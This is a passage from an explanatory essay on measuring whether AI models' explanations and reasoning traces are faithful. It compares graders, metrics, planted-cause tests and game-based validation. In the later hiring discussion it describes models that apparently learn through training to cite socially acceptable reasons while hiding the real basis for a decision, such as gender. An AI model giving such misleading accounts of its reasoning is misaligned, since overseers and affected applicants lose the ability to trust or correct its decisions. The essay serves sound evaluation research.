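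The same test can give different results depending on the grader. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer and used three graders to check whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. A program that searched for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the program missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the trace treated the hint as a reason rather than merely mentioning it, found that it did in 69.7%.

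For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the last two graders' figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. The choice of grader also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel and seventh under Claude. Matton and colleagues' fourth step relies on a similar judgement by GPT-4o, so another grader might have produced noticeably different scores. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to Barez and colleagues, argues that whether a trace mentions a hint can itself be a misleading sign of faithfulness.

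Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained small models to improve on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether they also improved on others. Four of their measures involve damaging or rewording the trace, as Lanham and colleagues did. Improving one of these four improved another in 96 of 144 cases, where chance would give about half. For a different type of measure, the researchers made the model forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Training on that type improved the other measures in 47 of 55 cases. The measures therefore have something in common, but a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on another.

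Agreement between measures can also mean less when the measures are closely related. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 between three measures, but all three calculate how much the same edit changed the answer. The study found much lower correlations, from 0.10 to 0.52, when it compared models on which languages and tasks had the most faithful traces.

Even if the measures agreed, they could all be wrong in the same way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead tested them on models whose reasons the researchers had set themselves. They gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. If someone asks whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. "Because Rihanna is a researcher" is then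 a faithful explanation for the first copy but not for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

None of the seven measures beat chance on all four tasks with both models tested. The best, which rewords the trace, did significantly better than chance in 5 of 8 comparisons. The measure that replaces the trace with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time when a Qwen model checked facts, but only 28% when a Gemma model did.

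Some of the failures are weaker evidence against the measures than they look. Two measures scored close to zero mainly because they tend to give both explanations the same score, and ties counted as failures. On one task, the edits had probably not worked, since the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other more than half the time. Even so, the gap between Qwen and Gemma on simple facts is a strong reason not to trust a measure on a new model just because it worked on another.

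A test that has held up better checks whether an explanation helps predict the model's decision in a similar case. Mayne and colleagues still found a benefit when they changed the predicting models, the prompts and the baseline, and when they used reasoning traces instead of finished explanations. The test doesn't require knowing the correct decision, so it works even for moral dilemmas.

### Validating a test in games first

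Games provide clean edits and known causes, so researchers could use games to find out which tests distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, then apply those tests in medicine or hiring. Researchers already do something similar with simpler tasks. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models on science questions with hints, where researchers can see which model admits to using the hint more often. It then checks whether new measures rank the two models the same way, before using some of those measures more widely. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

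In light of Young's results, such a validation carries over only if the grader and its instructions stay the same. The model should also be the same, unless the tester has shown that the test works on several very different models. The edits have to be about as clean as they were in the game, and the explanations have to name causes that an edit can remove. A test that works on "because the knight could reach e5" may not work on "because this candidate seemed a better fit".

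An edit can also change whether the model answers at all, whereas moving a knight doesn't make a chess engine refuse to play. In the bake-sale question, mentioning the men's wealth made GPT-4o refuse to choose, and it mostly still refused when Matton and colleagues swapped which man was rich. The effect became clear only when they removed all mention of wealth, so a tester who only swapped details would have missed most of it.

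A deeper objection is that false explanations probably have a different source outside games. When a chess model gives the wrong reason for a rook move, it is usually because the model can't report what happened inside it. Hiring differs from chess because some reasons for a decision are socially unacceptable. People who rate a model's answers will prefer one that cites skills to one that cites gender, so training can teach the model to give acceptable reasons without changing how it chooses. The raters can't correct this because they see nothing that shows the reason is false. A test that has only caught honest mistakes about chess may therefore be untried on the explanations that matter most. Matton and colleagues' examples fit this account, though they don't prove that training was responsible.

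This objection rules out assuming that a model's score in one domain holds in another. A model whose explanations are faithful in chess may well give unfaithful ones about job applicants, and all three models that Matton and colleagues tested scored lower on medicine than on social bias with the same method. The objection does less damage to the tests themselves, at least those that change the input. GPT-3.5 favors the woman in both versions of the nursing question, and no wording of its explanation can hide that. Tests that rely on reading the explanation, such as asking another model whether it fits the decision, are much more vulnerable.

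Games are also more useful for ruling tests out than for approving them. If a test can't identify a planted reason in chess, where edits are clean and trials are easy to repeat, there is little reason to trust it in a hospital. A test that passes in chess is worth trying in the new field, but it may still fail there.

That trial doesn't need a game, because a tester can plant a cause in any field. Plunkett and colleagues knew which preferences they had trained their models to have, even though nobody can say which flat is right for Macbeth. A researcher could similarly train a model to give extra weight to blood pressure in invented medical cases, then check whether Matton and colleagues' method detects that weight and flags explanations that leave it out. Even if it did, the method might miss causes that a model picks up in ordinary training, which may be more diffuse than planted ones.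 Validation on rules planted in chess would have the same weakness.
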